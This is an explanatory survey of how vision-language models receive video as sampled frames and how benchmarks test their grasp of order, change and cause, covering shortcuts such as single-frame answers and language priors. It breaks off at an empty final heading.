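# Keyframe sequences as a test of multi-frame reasoning in vision-language models

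## How does a vision-language model take in a video, and how is it scored?

A vision-language model, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, is an AI system that takes images and text as input and answers in text. For example, a user can give it a photograph of a receipt and ask for the total. Some of these models also take video, so users can ask them to summarise a lecture, find a moment in a long recording or explain what happened in a clip. Researchers measure these abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with known answers.

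A video contains information that a single image doesn't, such as the order of events, causal transitions and changes over time (Ok and Lee, 2026, *TEMPCORE*). A model's ability to follow these is important in practice because people often assume that a model with a high score on single images also understands events. That assumption may be wrong, and what the model receives when someone uploads a video helps explain why.

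### From a picture to tokens

A vision-language model is built around a language model, a network that produces text one token at a time. A token is a short word or part of a word, which the network represents as a list of numbers. A picture must be converted to the same form before the network can use it.

The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes how this works in Qwen3-VL, a family of open models. A vision encoder turns small patches of the picture into lists of numbers called features. A second, much smaller network then compresses each two-by-two block of features into one visual token. The language model processes these visual tokens and the word tokens together as one sequence.

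According to Anthropic's *Vision* guide, an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels takes up 1,296 tokens, about as many as a thousand English words.

### From a video to a row of pictures

A video is a sequence of still frames, typically 24 per second. Software usually selects some of these frames and gives them to the model as images, in order. *VAPOR* (2026) describes the input layout for InternVL, another open model. Each image comes after its label, from "Frame1" to "Frame64", and the question comes last.

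Qwen3-VL packs two consecutive frames into one group of tokens, as *Good Memory Has ECC* (2026) notes, and puts a written timestamp such as "3.0 seconds" before each group. For GPT-5, *MEDit-Bench* (2026), a video-editing benchmark, puts a line of text like "Frame at 2.5s" before each frame. For clips longer than 80 seconds, it tiles four consecutive frames into a single picture. In all these cases, the model gets information about time from the order of the frames and sometimes from written timestamps. Anthropic warns that if a user sends Claude an animated image, the model gets only the first frame, so it has neither.

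A ten-second clip of a kitchen might show a cup at the edge of a table, then a cat coming to sit beside it, and finally the cup broken on the floor. At 24 frames per second, the clip has 240 frames, and nearly every one looks like the one before.

The standard way to reduce the number of frames is uniform sampling, which takes frames at equal intervals regardless of what they show. Google does this by default for its Gemini models, at one frame per second, so the kitchen clip becomes ten frames. A cup takes about 0.4 seconds to fall from a table of ordinary height, so sampling at this rate would catch it in mid-air about two times in five. Google warns that this rate can miss detail in fast action.

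A person telling the same story in as few pictures as possible would choose differently. They would need only three, showing the cup alone at the edge, the cat beside the cup, and the cup in pieces. Keyframes are frames that a person or program chooses to represent a whole video, or the part that matters. A method for choosing them is called a frame selector.

### Why the number of frames is limited

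The frame budget is the number of frames a model gets for one video. The context window, the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once, limits this budget. It is 256,000 tokens for Qwen3-VL and a million for some Gemini models. Every frame uses up part of the window, and OpenAI, like other providers, bills for image tokens as it does for text.

Companies can fit longer videos into a model's context window by using fewer tokens for each frame. Google's *Media resolution* page lists 1,120 tokens for a still image by default and 70 for a frame of video. At such low settings, a million tokens can hold up to three hours of video, though each frame carries much less detail than a still image would.

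Researchers often stay far below these ceilings. *Moment-Video* (2026), which tests whether models notice very brief events, took one frame per second and at most 64 frames per video for the models that received frame sequences. GPT-5.4, accessed through Amazon's interface, got at most 50. Videos that exceeded the limit were thinned evenly over their whole length, which keeps the ending but widens the gaps between frames. *PhysBrain 1.5* (2026) describes the same effect with a target of two frames per second and a ceiling of 128. Under that ceiling, an hour-long film is reduced to one frame every 28 seconds, so the whole story of the cat and the cup could fall between two frames.

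The frame budget also affects the score. *VideoMemBench* (2026), which tests memory in conversations about videos, ran the largest Qwen3-VL model with four different budgets. The model scored 25.9% with 16 frames, 29.5% with 32, 31.7% with 64 and 34.4% with 128. More frames don't help every model equally, and the score of one small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, fell from 16.9% to 16.7% between 32 and 64 frames. Still, a video score depends on both the model and its frame budget, and budgets can differ widely within one benchmark. In *MEDit-Bench*, Qwen3-VL could take up to 2,048 frames per video, while InternVL3.5 got 32.

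Google offers an "agentic" mode for several 2026 models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash. In this mode, the model requests sections of the video as it works and adjusts the frame rate and resolution. Google reports about 7% better quality on long videos, with up to 88% fewer tokens. The one-pass method remains the default.

### Three kinds of test

The simplest kind of test is single-image question answering. A tester shows the model a photograph of a cat beside a cup, asks "What animal is next to the cup?" and marks "a cat" as correct. Real questions can be much harder, with geometry diagrams, dense charts or scanned documents, and some take several steps of mathematics. But each question has only one picture, so it can't test whether the model follows the order of events across images.

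*Video-MME* (Fu, Dai and colleagues, 2024) criticized both the models and their evaluation for focusing on static images. The main results table for the later Qwen3-VL has 66 rows, with seven listed under video understanding and two under questions about several images.

In captioning, the model writes a description and a program measures how closely it matches a reference text. The references tend to be short. In MSR-VTT, a common collection of clips about 20 seconds long, captions average 9.6 tokens, according to *Let's Think Frame by Frame with VIP* (Himakunthala, Ouyang and colleagues, 2023), which introduces a dataset for reasoning over keyframes.

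ROUGE-L is a typical measure of closeness. It finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, and compares its length with the length of each text. Suppose the reference for the kitchen clip is "a cat knocks a cup off a table", and a model writes "a cat sits next to a broken cup". Both have eight words, and they share four in order, "a cat … a cup", so the score is 4/8, or 0.5. Another model writes "the kitten pushed a mug onto the floor". This caption describes the event, which the first one missed, but it scores 0.125 because the only word it shares with the reference is "a".

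Newer measures reduce this problem. BERTScore compares words by numerical representations of their meaning, and SentenceBERT does the same for whole sentences, so "kitten" can count as close to "cat". All of them still measure similarity to one particular text, which isn't quite the same as being right about the video.

Multiple-choice video question answering avoids the problem, since the model only has to pick an option. Video-MME is probably the best-known example. Fu and colleagues collected 900 videos, from 11 seconds to an hour long, and wrote 2,700 questions with four options each. One question asks for the exact date of departure in a travel video. The frames show that Day 1 is May 31, 2021, while the speech or subtitles mention Yosemite National Park. The model receives the frames, then subtitles if the tester allows them, then the question. Its score is the percentage of questions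 it answers correctly. Epoch AI's *Video-MME* page, which tracks results over time, uses the score without subtitles.

Gemini 1.5 Pro led the first round in 2024 with 75.0% on that measure. By November 2025, the Qwen team was reporting 85.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 84.7% for GPT-5. Comparisons within the first round need some care because the number of frames varied. Fu and colleagues reported 59.9% for GPT-4V with 10 frames per video and 71.9% for GPT-4o with 384. Some of the 12-point gap may come from the better model and some from the extra frames, but the scores alone don't show how much each contributed.

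### Chance level

Random guessing gets about a quarter of Video-MME questions right, because each has four options. This chance level is one divided by the number of options, so it differs between benchmarks. *Addressing Blind Guessing* (Loginova, Shekhar and colleagues, 2024) lists three options per question for Perception Test and five for NExT-QA, which puts chance at 33% and 20%. *MMOU* (2026), a benchmark of long videos with sound, has ten options per question, so chance is 10%.

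Raw scores can mislead because chance level differs between benchmarks. In Loginova and colleagues' runs, the early video model Video-LLaMA scored 41.6% on Perception Test and 40.9% on NExT-QA. These scores are nearly equal, but the first is 8 points above chance and the second is 21.

A pure guesser's score on four-option questions also varies around the 25% average. Over 2,700 questions, it would fall between roughly 23% and 27% in nineteen tries out of twenty, so a score of 30% is unlikely to be luck. Over 100 questions, the same guesser could reach 33%.

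Models don't guess evenly, either. When Loginova and colleagues replaced the videos with black frames or made all the options identical, Video-LLaMA and Video-LLaVA strongly favoured the second option. This bias helps little on Video-MME, where Fu and colleagues spread the correct answers almost evenly over the four letters, so a model that always picked B would score 27.2%. A model can score higher without any frames if the wording of a question gives the answer away, and comparing its score with chance doesn't correct for this.

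### One frame, two frames or three

The three kitchen keyframes illustrate what answering a question can require. Suppose the first two show only the tabletop, and the third shows only the broken cup on the floor, with no cat in view.

| Question | Keyframes needed |
|---|---|
| What animal is in the kitchen? | the second |
| What lies on the floor? | the third |
| Was the cup still whole when the cat sat beside it? | the second |
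| Is the cat darker than the floor? | the second and the third |
| Where did the broken cup stand earlier? | the third, with the first or the second |
| What probably broke the cup? | all three |

The wording of a question is a poor guide to how many frames are needed to answer it. One frame is enough to tell whether the cup was still whole, because it shows the cat and the unbroken cup together, even though the words "still" and "when" make the question sound like it is about time.

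To compare the cat with the floor, a model has to join two pieces of evidence from two frames. That makes it a multi-hop question, one whose answer requires joining two or more separate pieces of evidence. Order plays no part in it: shuffle the frames and the cat is as dark as before. (A multi-hop question can even stay inside one frame, such as whether the cat or the cup is closer to the edge.)

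Only the last two questions in the table require sequential reasoning, which means drawing a conclusion that depends on how several frames relate in time, through order, change, cause or identity. To work out where the broken cup stood, a model has to treat the pieces on the floor and the cup on the table as the same object at two moments. If the three frames were shown in reverse, the pieces would appear before the whole cup on the table, and the sensible conclusion would be that there were two cups.

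The cause is the hardest part to work out. The first frame shows the cup standing safely before the cat came, the second shows the cat within reach of it just before the damage, and the third shows the damage. The answer is still an inference, since no frame shows a paw touching the cup, and someone may have bumped the table.

How many frames a question needs also depends on what the frames show. If the third picture had shown the cat sitting among the pieces, a model could have named the culprit from that picture alone, without any evidence that the cup had been on a table.

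## What can a single image not test?

A single frame can show who broke a cup if it captures the right moment, but some facts about a video do not appear in any single frame.

Order is the simplest thing a single image can't test. A photograph of a man with his hand on a half-open door fits a video of him opening the door and a video of him closing it equally well. A single image also can't test whether a model recognizes changes of state or their causes. One frame can show that a liquid is cloudy, but not that it was clear a moment earlier. If a man presses a switch twice and the light ends up off, a picture of his finger on the switch doesn't show which press turned it off.

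A single image cannot test whether a model understands duration or repetition. Someone who holds a cup for two seconds looks the same in any one frame as someone who holds it for ten, and a person's second clap looks like their third. Testing whether a model can recognize a broken cup as the one that was whole earlier also takes at least two frames.

A single frame cannot prove that something never happened. A frame showing a cat's paw on a cup proves that the cat touched it, but proving that the cat never touched it takes the whole video. Even a good set of keyframes leaves gaps in which a touch could have happened.

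A model can often guess what happened from one frame and some knowledge of the world. For example, a photograph of a diver in mid-air almost certainly shows someone falling towards the water, because people don't rise out of a pool into the air. A fair test has to cancel out this advantage.

### Why a system that ignores order scores 50%

One way to test whether a system uses frame order is to show it every clip twice, once forward and once backward, and ask which way the clip is playing. A system that ignores order has the same information both times, so it can't do better than chance on average.

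A clip is a sequence of frames, v = (x₁, x₂, …, x_T), and its reverse is R(v) = (x_T, …, x₂, x₁), in the notation of *Tracing the Arrow of Time* (Han, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). Both contain the same frames, so a system that describes each frame perfectly but ignores their order must give the same answer for both. If the question is whether the clip is playing forward or backward, the system gets one right and one wrong.

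Guessing doesn't help. If the system answers "forward" with probability p, it must use the same p for both versions of the clip. It is then right with probability p on the forward clip and 1 − p on the backward one, so its average score is ½p + ½(1 − p) = ½. Better image recognition may change p, but it doesn't change the average score.

The same is true of a system that sees one frame picked at random. The first frame alone would give a little more information, since a clip that opens on a huge splash is more likely to be running backward. The proof requires equal numbers of forward and backward clips. If nine clips in ten ran forward, a system that always answered "forward" would score 90%.

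### How models do on forward and backward clips

Matta, Pereira and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Which Way Does Time Flow?* with 212 three-second clips, each played forward and backward. The clips come from an earlier psychology experiment and show things like falling objects, explosions and people cutting something up. The team kept only clips whose direction human viewers largely agreed on, and left out back-and-forth motion that looks natural either way.

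People got 89.2% right. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best among the models at 61.1%, and GPT-5 scored 56.1% at its default setting. The open model Qwen2-VL-7B scored exactly 50.0% and identified no backward clips correctly, which is the pattern the proof predicts for a system that ignores order. This isn't quite conclusive, since a model could register the order and still answer "forward" every time because of a bias toward that answer. GPT-4o also favored "forward", giving that answer for 87% of the clips.

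GPT-4.1 scored 57.3% at two frames per second and only 60.6% at 30, which is every frame in the clip. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 61.1% to 58.7% when Matta and colleagues raised its reasoning effort from low to high.

Han and colleagues looked for where models lose the order of frames. They froze the vision encoders of several models and trained a small classifier on their output to tell forward clips from backward ones. The classifier's accuracy stayed at about 50% for encoders that mostly process frames one by one, but reached up to 88.8% for encoders that process many frames jointly. A complete model built around one of these better encoders still scored 50.0%, because the network that passes features to the language model scrambled the order. After they substituted a simpler network that kept the frames separate and trained the model on forward and backward clips, it reached 98.1%,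 higher than people scored.

So blindness to order comes from how particular models are designed and trained, and isn't a limit on vision-language models in general. But the training mostly taught this one skill, adding at most 6.0 points on another test of direction and 1.3 points on a broader benchmark of temporal questions.

Backward clips are rare in training data, so a low score on them may partly reflect how unusual the footage is. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026) lends this some support, because both model families it tested did worse on reversed clips under normal viewing conditions. A better test would use two ordinary videos that differ only in what happens over time.

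### TimeBlind

*TimeBlind* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a test with 600 instances. Each contains a minimal pair, two videos with the same static content (person, props, room and camera angle) that differ only in how events unfold. In one pair, a person shakes a cup in one video and holds it still in the other. GPT-5 drafted most of the scenarios and questions. The team then filmed 58% of the pairs with volunteers, found 24% online and simulated the rest. Two reviewers had to approve every video and question.

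Each pair comes with two complementary questions, so the correct answer to each question flips from one video to the other. For a man at a door, the four trials might look like this:

| Question | Video of him opening it | Video of him closing it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the man open the door? | yes | no |
| Does the man close the door? | no | yes |

The model gets one video and one question at a time. An instance counts as solved only if all four answers are right, because shortcuts can get half of them right. A model that always answers "yes" gets two of the four. So does a model that ignores the video and picks whatever sounds more plausible, because its answer to each question stays the same while the correct answer changes between videos. A model that looks at the pictures but not their order might decide that the man is opening the door in both videos, and so get both answers right for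 one video and both wrong for the other. All of these shortcuts score 50% on single answers and 0% on instances. Random guessing has a one in sixteen chance of getting all four answers right, so it solves about 6.3% of instances.

Here are the main results, with the models receiving one frame per second:

| | Single answers right | All four right |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 6.3% |
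| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.2% | 13.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.9% | 25.8% |
| Molmo2-8B | 68.7% | 31.2% |
| GPT-5 | 77.3% | 46.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.2% | 48.2% |
| People | 99.3% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5, one random frame | 52.2% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5, no video | 47.3% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5, shuffled frames | 49.6% | 3.0% |

The two columns are consistent despite the gap between them. If a model can solve a share k of the instances and gets two of the four answers right on the rest, its score on single answers is k + (1 − k)/2. For Gemini 3 Pro's 76.2%, that gives a k of about 52%, close to the 48.2% it actually solved. A score of 76% on a two-way choice therefore corresponds to solving about half of the instances, not three quarters.

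The last three rows are control conditions, which alter the input to test what a score depends on. With one frame, no video or shuffled frames, GPT-5 fell to the level of guessing on single answers. On whole instances it fell below 6.3%, which makes sense because a model that answers consistently but can't tell the two videos apart should solve none. GPT-5's 46.3% therefore depends on seeing several frames in the right order. By contrast, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Video-Index* that models kept a median of 96% of their accuracy after a shuffle across 51 existing benchmarks.

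### Which temporal facts are hardest?

Li and colleagues sorted their instances into events (what happened, such as opening or closing), attributes (how it happened, including speed, force, duration and the number of repetitions) and logic (how several events fit together, including cause). GPT-5 solved 58.3% of the event instances, 32.4% of the attribute instances and 48.4% of the logic instances. Gemini 3 Pro solved 49.5%, 37.3% and 58.3%, respectively. Qwen3-VL-235B solved 45.1% of the event instances but only 12.7% of the attribute instances, so it could often tell what someone did but rarely how they did it.

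The logic group draws on James Allen's 1983 system for describing how two stretches of time can relate. For example, a phone call can end before a kettle starts heating (before) or at the moment it starts (meets). The call can begin first and end partway through the heating (overlaps). It can also begin with the heating and end sooner (starts), fall entirely inside it (during), or begin later and end with it (finishes). Each of these six has an inverse, with the call and the heating swapped. The two can also begin and end together (equals), which makes thirteen relations.

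A single frame can rule out some of the thirteen temporal relations on Allen's list. A picture of someone on the phone next to a heating kettle, for example, rules out "before", "meets" and their inverses. Choosing between the remaining nine requires knowing which event began first and which ended first. TimeBlind covers all thirteen relations. Gemini 3 Pro solved 69.4% of these instances, GPT-5 49.1% and Qwen3-VL-235B 21.3%.

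Some of the failures may come from missing frames. An average TimeBlind clip lasts 8.5 seconds, so at one frame per second a model gets only eight or nine frames. At five frames per second, Gemini 3 Pro rose to 56.2% and Qwen3-VL-235B rose from 25.8% to 35.0%, but Gemini 3 Pro still scored 42 points below people. At ten frames per second, both models' scores dropped, with Gemini 3 Pro back to 49.7%.

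Li and colleagues tested extra reasoning on a random 30% of the instances. GPT-5 went from 46.7% to 50.0%, a gain of six instances out of 180, which could easily be luck. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-235B gained more, from 25.6% to 36.1%. Reasoning can probably help a model compare what it has already picked up from the frames, but it can't recover a movement that the encoder never captured.

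Newer models have succeeded Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, which date from 2025, but results from 2026 on related tests suggest that the difficulty remains. On *Moment-Video*, which tests very brief events, Seed-2.0-Pro led with 39.6%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 26.9% and GPT-5.4 scored 20.4%. These scores reflect the sampling rate as well as understanding. *TempCloze* (2026) removes the middle of a video and has the model pick the missing piece from several candidates. The 31 models tested could usually find plausible content but had much more trouble choosing the piece that lined up in time. *The Shape of Time* (2026) gives examples in which Qwen3.5 failed to notice that a clip had been reversed, such as one of a child turning around.

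### Questions people ask on camera

TimeBlind is deliberately hard, so the gap may not matter for ordinary use. *Can Vision-Language Models Answer Face to Face Questions in the Real-World?* (Pourreza, Dagli and colleagues, 2025) uses more everyday material. Its 2,900 clips each show a crowd worker filming themselves for about five seconds while asking one question aloud, such as "What color is this book?" or "How many times did I clap?" A language model marked the models' answers against a human reference.

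Pourreza and colleagues then split the questions into static and temporal ones. Static questions concern the colour, number, name, position or printed text of objects, and temporal questions mostly concern actions.

| | Static questions | Temporal questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 88.4% | 86.5% | 2.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.2% | 46.1% | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.1% | 44.1% | 22.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 67.1% | 46.4% | 20.7 |
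| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.7% | 37.0% | 20.7 |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 62.4% | 45.3% | 17.2 |

The person found both kinds about equally easy. Every model dropped by at least 17 points, and all but VideoLLaMA3 by more than 19.

The human score comes from one annotator on 300 clips, so the 2-point gap is a rough estimate. The temporal group also includes a few questions about sound and setting, such as "What room am I in?", but removing them would change GPT-4o's temporal score by less than half a point.

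Counting accounts for far more of the gap. GPT-4o correctly answered only 7.6% of the questions about how often someone did something, against 85.7% for the person. Judging by the scores for each category, leaving out the counting questions would shrink GPT-4o's gap to the person from 19 points to about 8, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 22 to about 15. GPT-4o also received only four frames per clip, which is too few to count five claps. So the small number of frames may explain a good part of GPT-4o's deficit, but a real gap remains.

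### Does single-image skill carry over?

One argument for single-image tests is that their scores should predict at least part of a model's video score. To work out that a door is closing, a model has to recognise a door, a hand and an angle in each frame, so a model that reads pictures badly will do badly on videos too.

In Pourreza and colleagues' results, Qwen3-VL-8B beat the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B by 9.4 points on both static and temporal questions. The newer model's improvements seem to have helped equally with both, and the gap between static and temporal questions stayed at 20.7 points.

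*EgoIntent* (2026) shows how much models can do with single-image skill. Its first-person clips stop before the outcome of an action, and the model has to work out what the person is doing, why, and what comes next. On a subset of 640 steps, four models scored 34 to 41 points higher with the video than with only the name of the scene, so they clearly used the visual content. Yet three of the four did better with just the last frame than with the whole clip in order. Only Molmo2-8B did reliably better with the frames in order than with them shuffled, by 2.4 points.

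Skill with single images is no help with some videos. Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Time Blindness*, made videos in which every frame looks like random noise and a shape or word is visible only in how the noise changes. People recognised the content more than 98% of the time, and the models tested scored 0%. Few real videos are like this, so the result doesn't undo the case for carry-over. In most footage a model needs to read each image well, and a single-image test is a sensible way to check that. But it can't show whether the model will also notice changes between frames, such as a door closing.

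## Why can captioning and video question-answering benchmarks be passed from one frame or none?

A model can pass many video benchmarks without following anything over time, even though video can test things a single image can't, such as whether a door is opening or closing. Sometimes one frame is enough to answer the question correctly, which is called a single-frame shortcut. Sometimes the model can guess the answer from the wording of the question and options without seeing anything, which is called using a language prior. A benchmark score doesn't separate these answers from answers that used the whole video, so researchers rerun the benchmark with frames removed or shuffled.

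### What a short caption leaves out

Captions in MSR-VTT average about 9.3 words, according to *A Comprehensive Review of the Video-to-Text Problem* (2021), so they have room for little more than the gist of a clip. Crowd workers wrote 20 captions for each of the dataset's 10,000 clips. The average clip has only two shots, according to *What's in a Caption?* (2022), so many clips probably show much the same scene from start to finish.

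The older MSVD dataset is simpler still. Its makers asked workers to find YouTube clips showing one specific short action, and the clips last 4 to 10 seconds. *Less Is More* (2018), which presents a captioning system that picks its own frames, describes MSVD as very suitable for using only some of the frames.

*Fighting FIRe with FIRE* (2022) compares the shortest and longest captions in MSR-VTT. One short caption, "sports are being played", fits almost any frame of a match. A long one describes a woman stirring soup, sprinkling in a spice and adding some liquid, and a single frame could show only one of those steps. About 650 of the 1,000 test captions are known to fit more than one video. Such captions can't depend much on how events unfold in any one video, so a model that describes one typical frame can match much of the reference text.

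Longer captions only partly solve this. "A man in a red shirt stands beside a blue car in the rain" has 14 words but can be written from one frame.

### Training a model on one frame at a time

Lei, Berg and Bansal (2022), in *Revealing Single Frame Bias for Video-and-Language Learning*, measured how little existing tests depended on time. They compared Singularity, a model they trained on a single random frame from each video, with models trained on many frames. Their main test was retrieval, in which a model gets a caption and has to find the matching video in a large collection.

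On MSR-VTT, Singularity ranked the right video first for 41.5% of captions. CLIP4Clip reached 42.0%, but it was trained on 12 frames per video and pretrained on over 20 times as much data. Singularity beat CLIP4Clip by 11.1 points on DiDeMo and 6.6 points on ActivityNet Captions.

Lei and colleagues also built a version of Singularity that trains on four frames and marks their order. They tested both versions on two new tasks made from Something-Something v2, a collection of clips in which people do simple things with objects. In the "label" task, a caption might be "Throwing keys in the air and catching it". In the "template" task, the word "something" replaces the object, so the model has only the action to go on. This table shows how often each version ranked the right video first, with the same 5 million images and videos used in pre-training:

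| Test | Trained on one frame | Trained on four ordered frames |
|---|---|---|
| MSR-VTT | 36.8% | 39.9% |
| DiDeMo | 47.4% | 49.2% |
| ActivityNet Captions | 43.0% | 45.9% |
| Something-Something, label | 36.4% | 44.1% |
| Something-Something, template | 42.0% | 77.0% |

Training on ordered frames adds 2 to 3 points on the established tests but 35 points on the template task, so following an action hardly improves a model's score on the established tests.

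Lei and colleagues tested Singularity on 12 or 32 frames per video, so its results don't quite show that one frame is enough. Because the model processed each frame separately, with nothing to mark the frames' order, the results do show that a model could do well on these tests without knowing that order.

*ATM* (Chen, Zhu and Kong, 2023) also removed frames at test time. On NExT-QA, whose questions mostly concern causes and the order of actions, it gave models only the middle one of 16 short clips from each video. Accuracy on the test set fell by 5.13 points for the paper's own model, but by only 0.84 points, from 55.70%, for VGT, an earlier model pre-trained on extra videos. Random guessing gets 20%, so VGT's score came almost entirely from the middle of the video and the text.

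### The audit behind TVBench

In *Lost in Time*, Cores, Dorkenwald and colleagues (2024) ran similar checks on the larger models of 2024. One benchmark they checked was MVBench, a set of 20 tasks designed to need more than a single frame. They gave each model the same questions with no video, one random frame, shuffled frames, reversed frames and the normal video. They then built a replacement, TVBench, and ran the same checks on it.

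| Input | MVBench, Gemini 1.5 Pro | MVBench, Tarsier-34B | TVBench, Gemini 1.5 Pro | TVBench, Tarsier-34B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 27.3% | 27.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Text only | 38.2% | 35.7% | 33.6% | 34.4% |
| One random frame | 48.5% | 45.1% | 36.3% | 35.0% |
| Shuffled frames | 56.8% | 61.2% | 36.1% | 38.0% |
| Reversed frames | 53.1% | 67.7% | 27.0% | 27.2% |
| Normal video | 60.5% | 67.6% | 47.6% | 55.5% |

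On MVBench, Tarsier-34B did as well with the video running backward as forward. The rest of the video added only 1.3 points for GPT-4o, which scored 47.8% from one random frame and 49.1% from the whole video. Frame order also mattered little on NExT-QA, where Tarsier-34B scored 47.6% from the text alone, 71.3% with one frame, 78.5% with shuffled frames and 79.0% with the normal video.

Much of MVBench's language prior came from how its makers wrote the questions. ChatGPT helped produce them for 11 of the 20 tasks, and some wrong options made no sense, such as removing something "into" something. The answers were also unbalanced. In the action-counting task, "3" was correct for 90 of the 200 questions. GPT-4o answered "3" to 88 of them without any video and scored 44.0%, while the best video model scored 46.5%. Other questions named characters from the television series *House*, so a model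 could answer from information about the show instead of the clip.

Models can still guess when the answer options are removed. Cores and colleagues tested three benchmarks with free-text answers and found questions like "Which hand of the person in black wears a watch?", where "left" is a good guess without seeing the video. Free-text answers also have to be marked, and the scores changed with the model that marked them. Llama 3 answered questions about MSVD clips without seeing them and scored 29.1% when GPT-3.5 marked the answers and 51.9% when Llama 3 marked its own.

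TVBench has ten tasks, which use short questions from fixed templates and wrong options that fit the video. For a clip that moves from a prison to a bus, one MVBench option was "From work to the gym", which a model can reject from a single frame. TVBench offers only "From prison to the bus" and "From the bus to prison", so the model has to know which scene came first.

When the frames ran backward, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 7.7% on TVBench's questions about the direction of movement, far below the 25% it would get by guessing. It evidently followed the order of the frames and gave the opposite answer.

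A single frame can still help a model on TVBench. When asked which of two actions came first, GPT-4o scored 62.1% from one random frame, compared with 50% for guessing. By November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 87.35% on TVBench and GPT-6.1 Sol 86.71%. The text-only and single-frame results in the table come from 2024 models, and newer models may find cues in the wording that Gemini 1.5 Pro missed.

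### How to read the control conditions together

Each control condition removes one kind of information, so the gaps between them help show where a score comes from. Suppose a model takes a benchmark of 500 questions with four options each. These numbers are invented:

| Input | Score | Gain over the row above | What the gain measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% | | |
| Question and options, no frames | 38% | 13 points | The language prior |
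| One random frame | 55% | 17 points | What a still picture shows |
| All frames, shuffled | 70% | 15 points | More pictures, in any order |
| All frames, in order | 72% | 2 points | The order of the frames |

The shuffled run shows that 15 of the 17 points the model gained over a single frame came from seeing more frames. For example, a question about whether a dog appears in the video gets easier with more frames, even though their order doesn't matter. Without the shuffled run, someone could mistake either the 72% score or the 17-point gain for evidence that the model understands events.

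The last 2 points may also be luck. They amount to a net gain of ten questions, which could mean that the right order corrected 25 answers and made 15 wrong. If each change were equally likely to help or hurt, a split at least that uneven would happen about 15% of the time.

A benchmark's average can also hide differences between kinds of questions. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* breaks down results on TempCompass, a benchmark of short videos, for two families of open models. This table gives the gains in points for Molmo2 and Qwen3-VL, in that order:

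| Question type | Full video over one frame | Ordered frames over shuffled ones |
|---|---|---|
| Change in an attribute, such as colour | 46 and 52 | 37 and 37 |
| Order of events | 29 and 21 | 33 and 30 |
| Direction of movement | 17 and 19 | 14 and 12 |
| Speed | 11 and 11 | 5 and 1 |
| Type of action | 9 and 5 | 1 and 1 |

Questions about speed need several frames but hardly depend on their order. Questions about the type of action depend little on having several frames or on their order. With blank frames, the models answered about half of the action-type questions correctly, compared with 29% for guessing.

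The choice of the single frame also matters. On questions about the order of events, putting shuffled frames in order helps more than going from one frame to the full video. One frame therefore works better than the full set shuffled, even though the shuffled set includes that frame, because the single frame was always the first one and so reveals what happened first. Using a random or middle frame avoids this leak.

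### TempCore's question-by-question audit

A benchmark's average score doesn't show which questions depend on the video. Ok and Lee checked each question in six benchmarks, using eight open models with 256 million to 8 billion parameters.

They first took ten frames per second from each video. A separate network called SigLIP then scored how well each frame f matched a text t, which was the question together with its correct answer:

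s(f, t) = σ(cos(E_V(f), E_T(t)))

E_V turns the frame into a list of numbers, and E_T does the same for the text. The cosine (cos) is higher the more closely the two lists point in the same direction, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The text includes the correct answer because the aim is to diagnose the benchmark, but a model being tested would not be given that answer.

Each of the eight models then answered every question twice, once with the 32 best-matching frames and once with the 32 worst. To stop all 32 from coming out of the same moment, the method goes through the video second by second and takes one frame from each before returning for another. Frame Selection Sensitivity (FSS) is the average difference between the two runs:

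FSS = (1/M) × Σ (a⁺ − a⁻)

M is the number of models. For each model, a⁺ is 1 if it answered correctly with the best frames and 0 if not, and a⁻ is defined the same way for the worst frames. A high FSS means the choice of frames matters for that question.

The models also answered every question with a plain gray image in place of the frames. The Language Independence Score (LIS) is the share of models that got it wrong:

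LIS = 1 − (1/M) × Σ n

Here, n is 1 if a model answers correctly without frames and 0 otherwise. Suppose six of the eight models answer a question correctly with the best frames, three with the worst and one with no frames. The question's FSS is (6 − 3)/8, or 0.375, and its LIS is 1 − 1/8, or 0.875.

Ok and Lee call a question trivial if its LIS is 0.50 or lower, which means at least half of the models answered it correctly without seeing any frames. They call the rest temporally sensitive if the FSS is above 0.15 or below −0.15. With eight models, FSS moves in steps of 0.125, so the result has to change for a net of at least two models. The example above passes both thresholds. The remaining questions are frame-agnostic, meaning the models needed frames but which frames they got made little difference.

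| Benchmark | Trivial | Frame-agnostic | Temporally sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVBench | 33.4% | 61.0% | 5.5% |
| NExT-QA | 37.0% | 55.7% | 7.3% |
| EgoSchema | 20.2% | 60.6% | 19.2% |
| LongVideoBench | 36.6% | 43.9% | 19.5% |
| Video-MME | 31.3% | 43.0% | 25.6% |
| MLVU | 35.6% | 33.4% | 31.0% |

Only 5.5% to 31.0% of the questions depended on both vision and the choice of frames. This share was highest for benchmarks with long videos, where choosing better frames also raised scores most.

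The highest score without frames was 49.8%, by Qwen3-VL-8B on NExT-QA. Luck also adds questions to the trivial group, because eight independent guessers would reach the 50% threshold on about 11% of four-option questions. The models' training data may also have included some of the benchmarks. On a sample of 300 LongVideoBench questions, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 45.3% without frames, while the text-only model it was built from scored 32.0%. That gap could come from exposure to the benchmark during training or from more practice with multiple-choice questions.

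Frame-agnostic questions are common partly because videos often show the same content in many frames. *When Does Temporal Grounding Help Video Reasoning?* (2026) reports a test of three open models on four benchmarks whose makers had marked the part of each video containing the evidence. Deleting that part lowered accuracy only slightly more than deleting a random part of the same length. In three examples from NExT-QA videos, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered incorrectly without the video but correctly with only the marked part deleted, because the remaining frames showed the same activity.

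### What frame sensitivity misses

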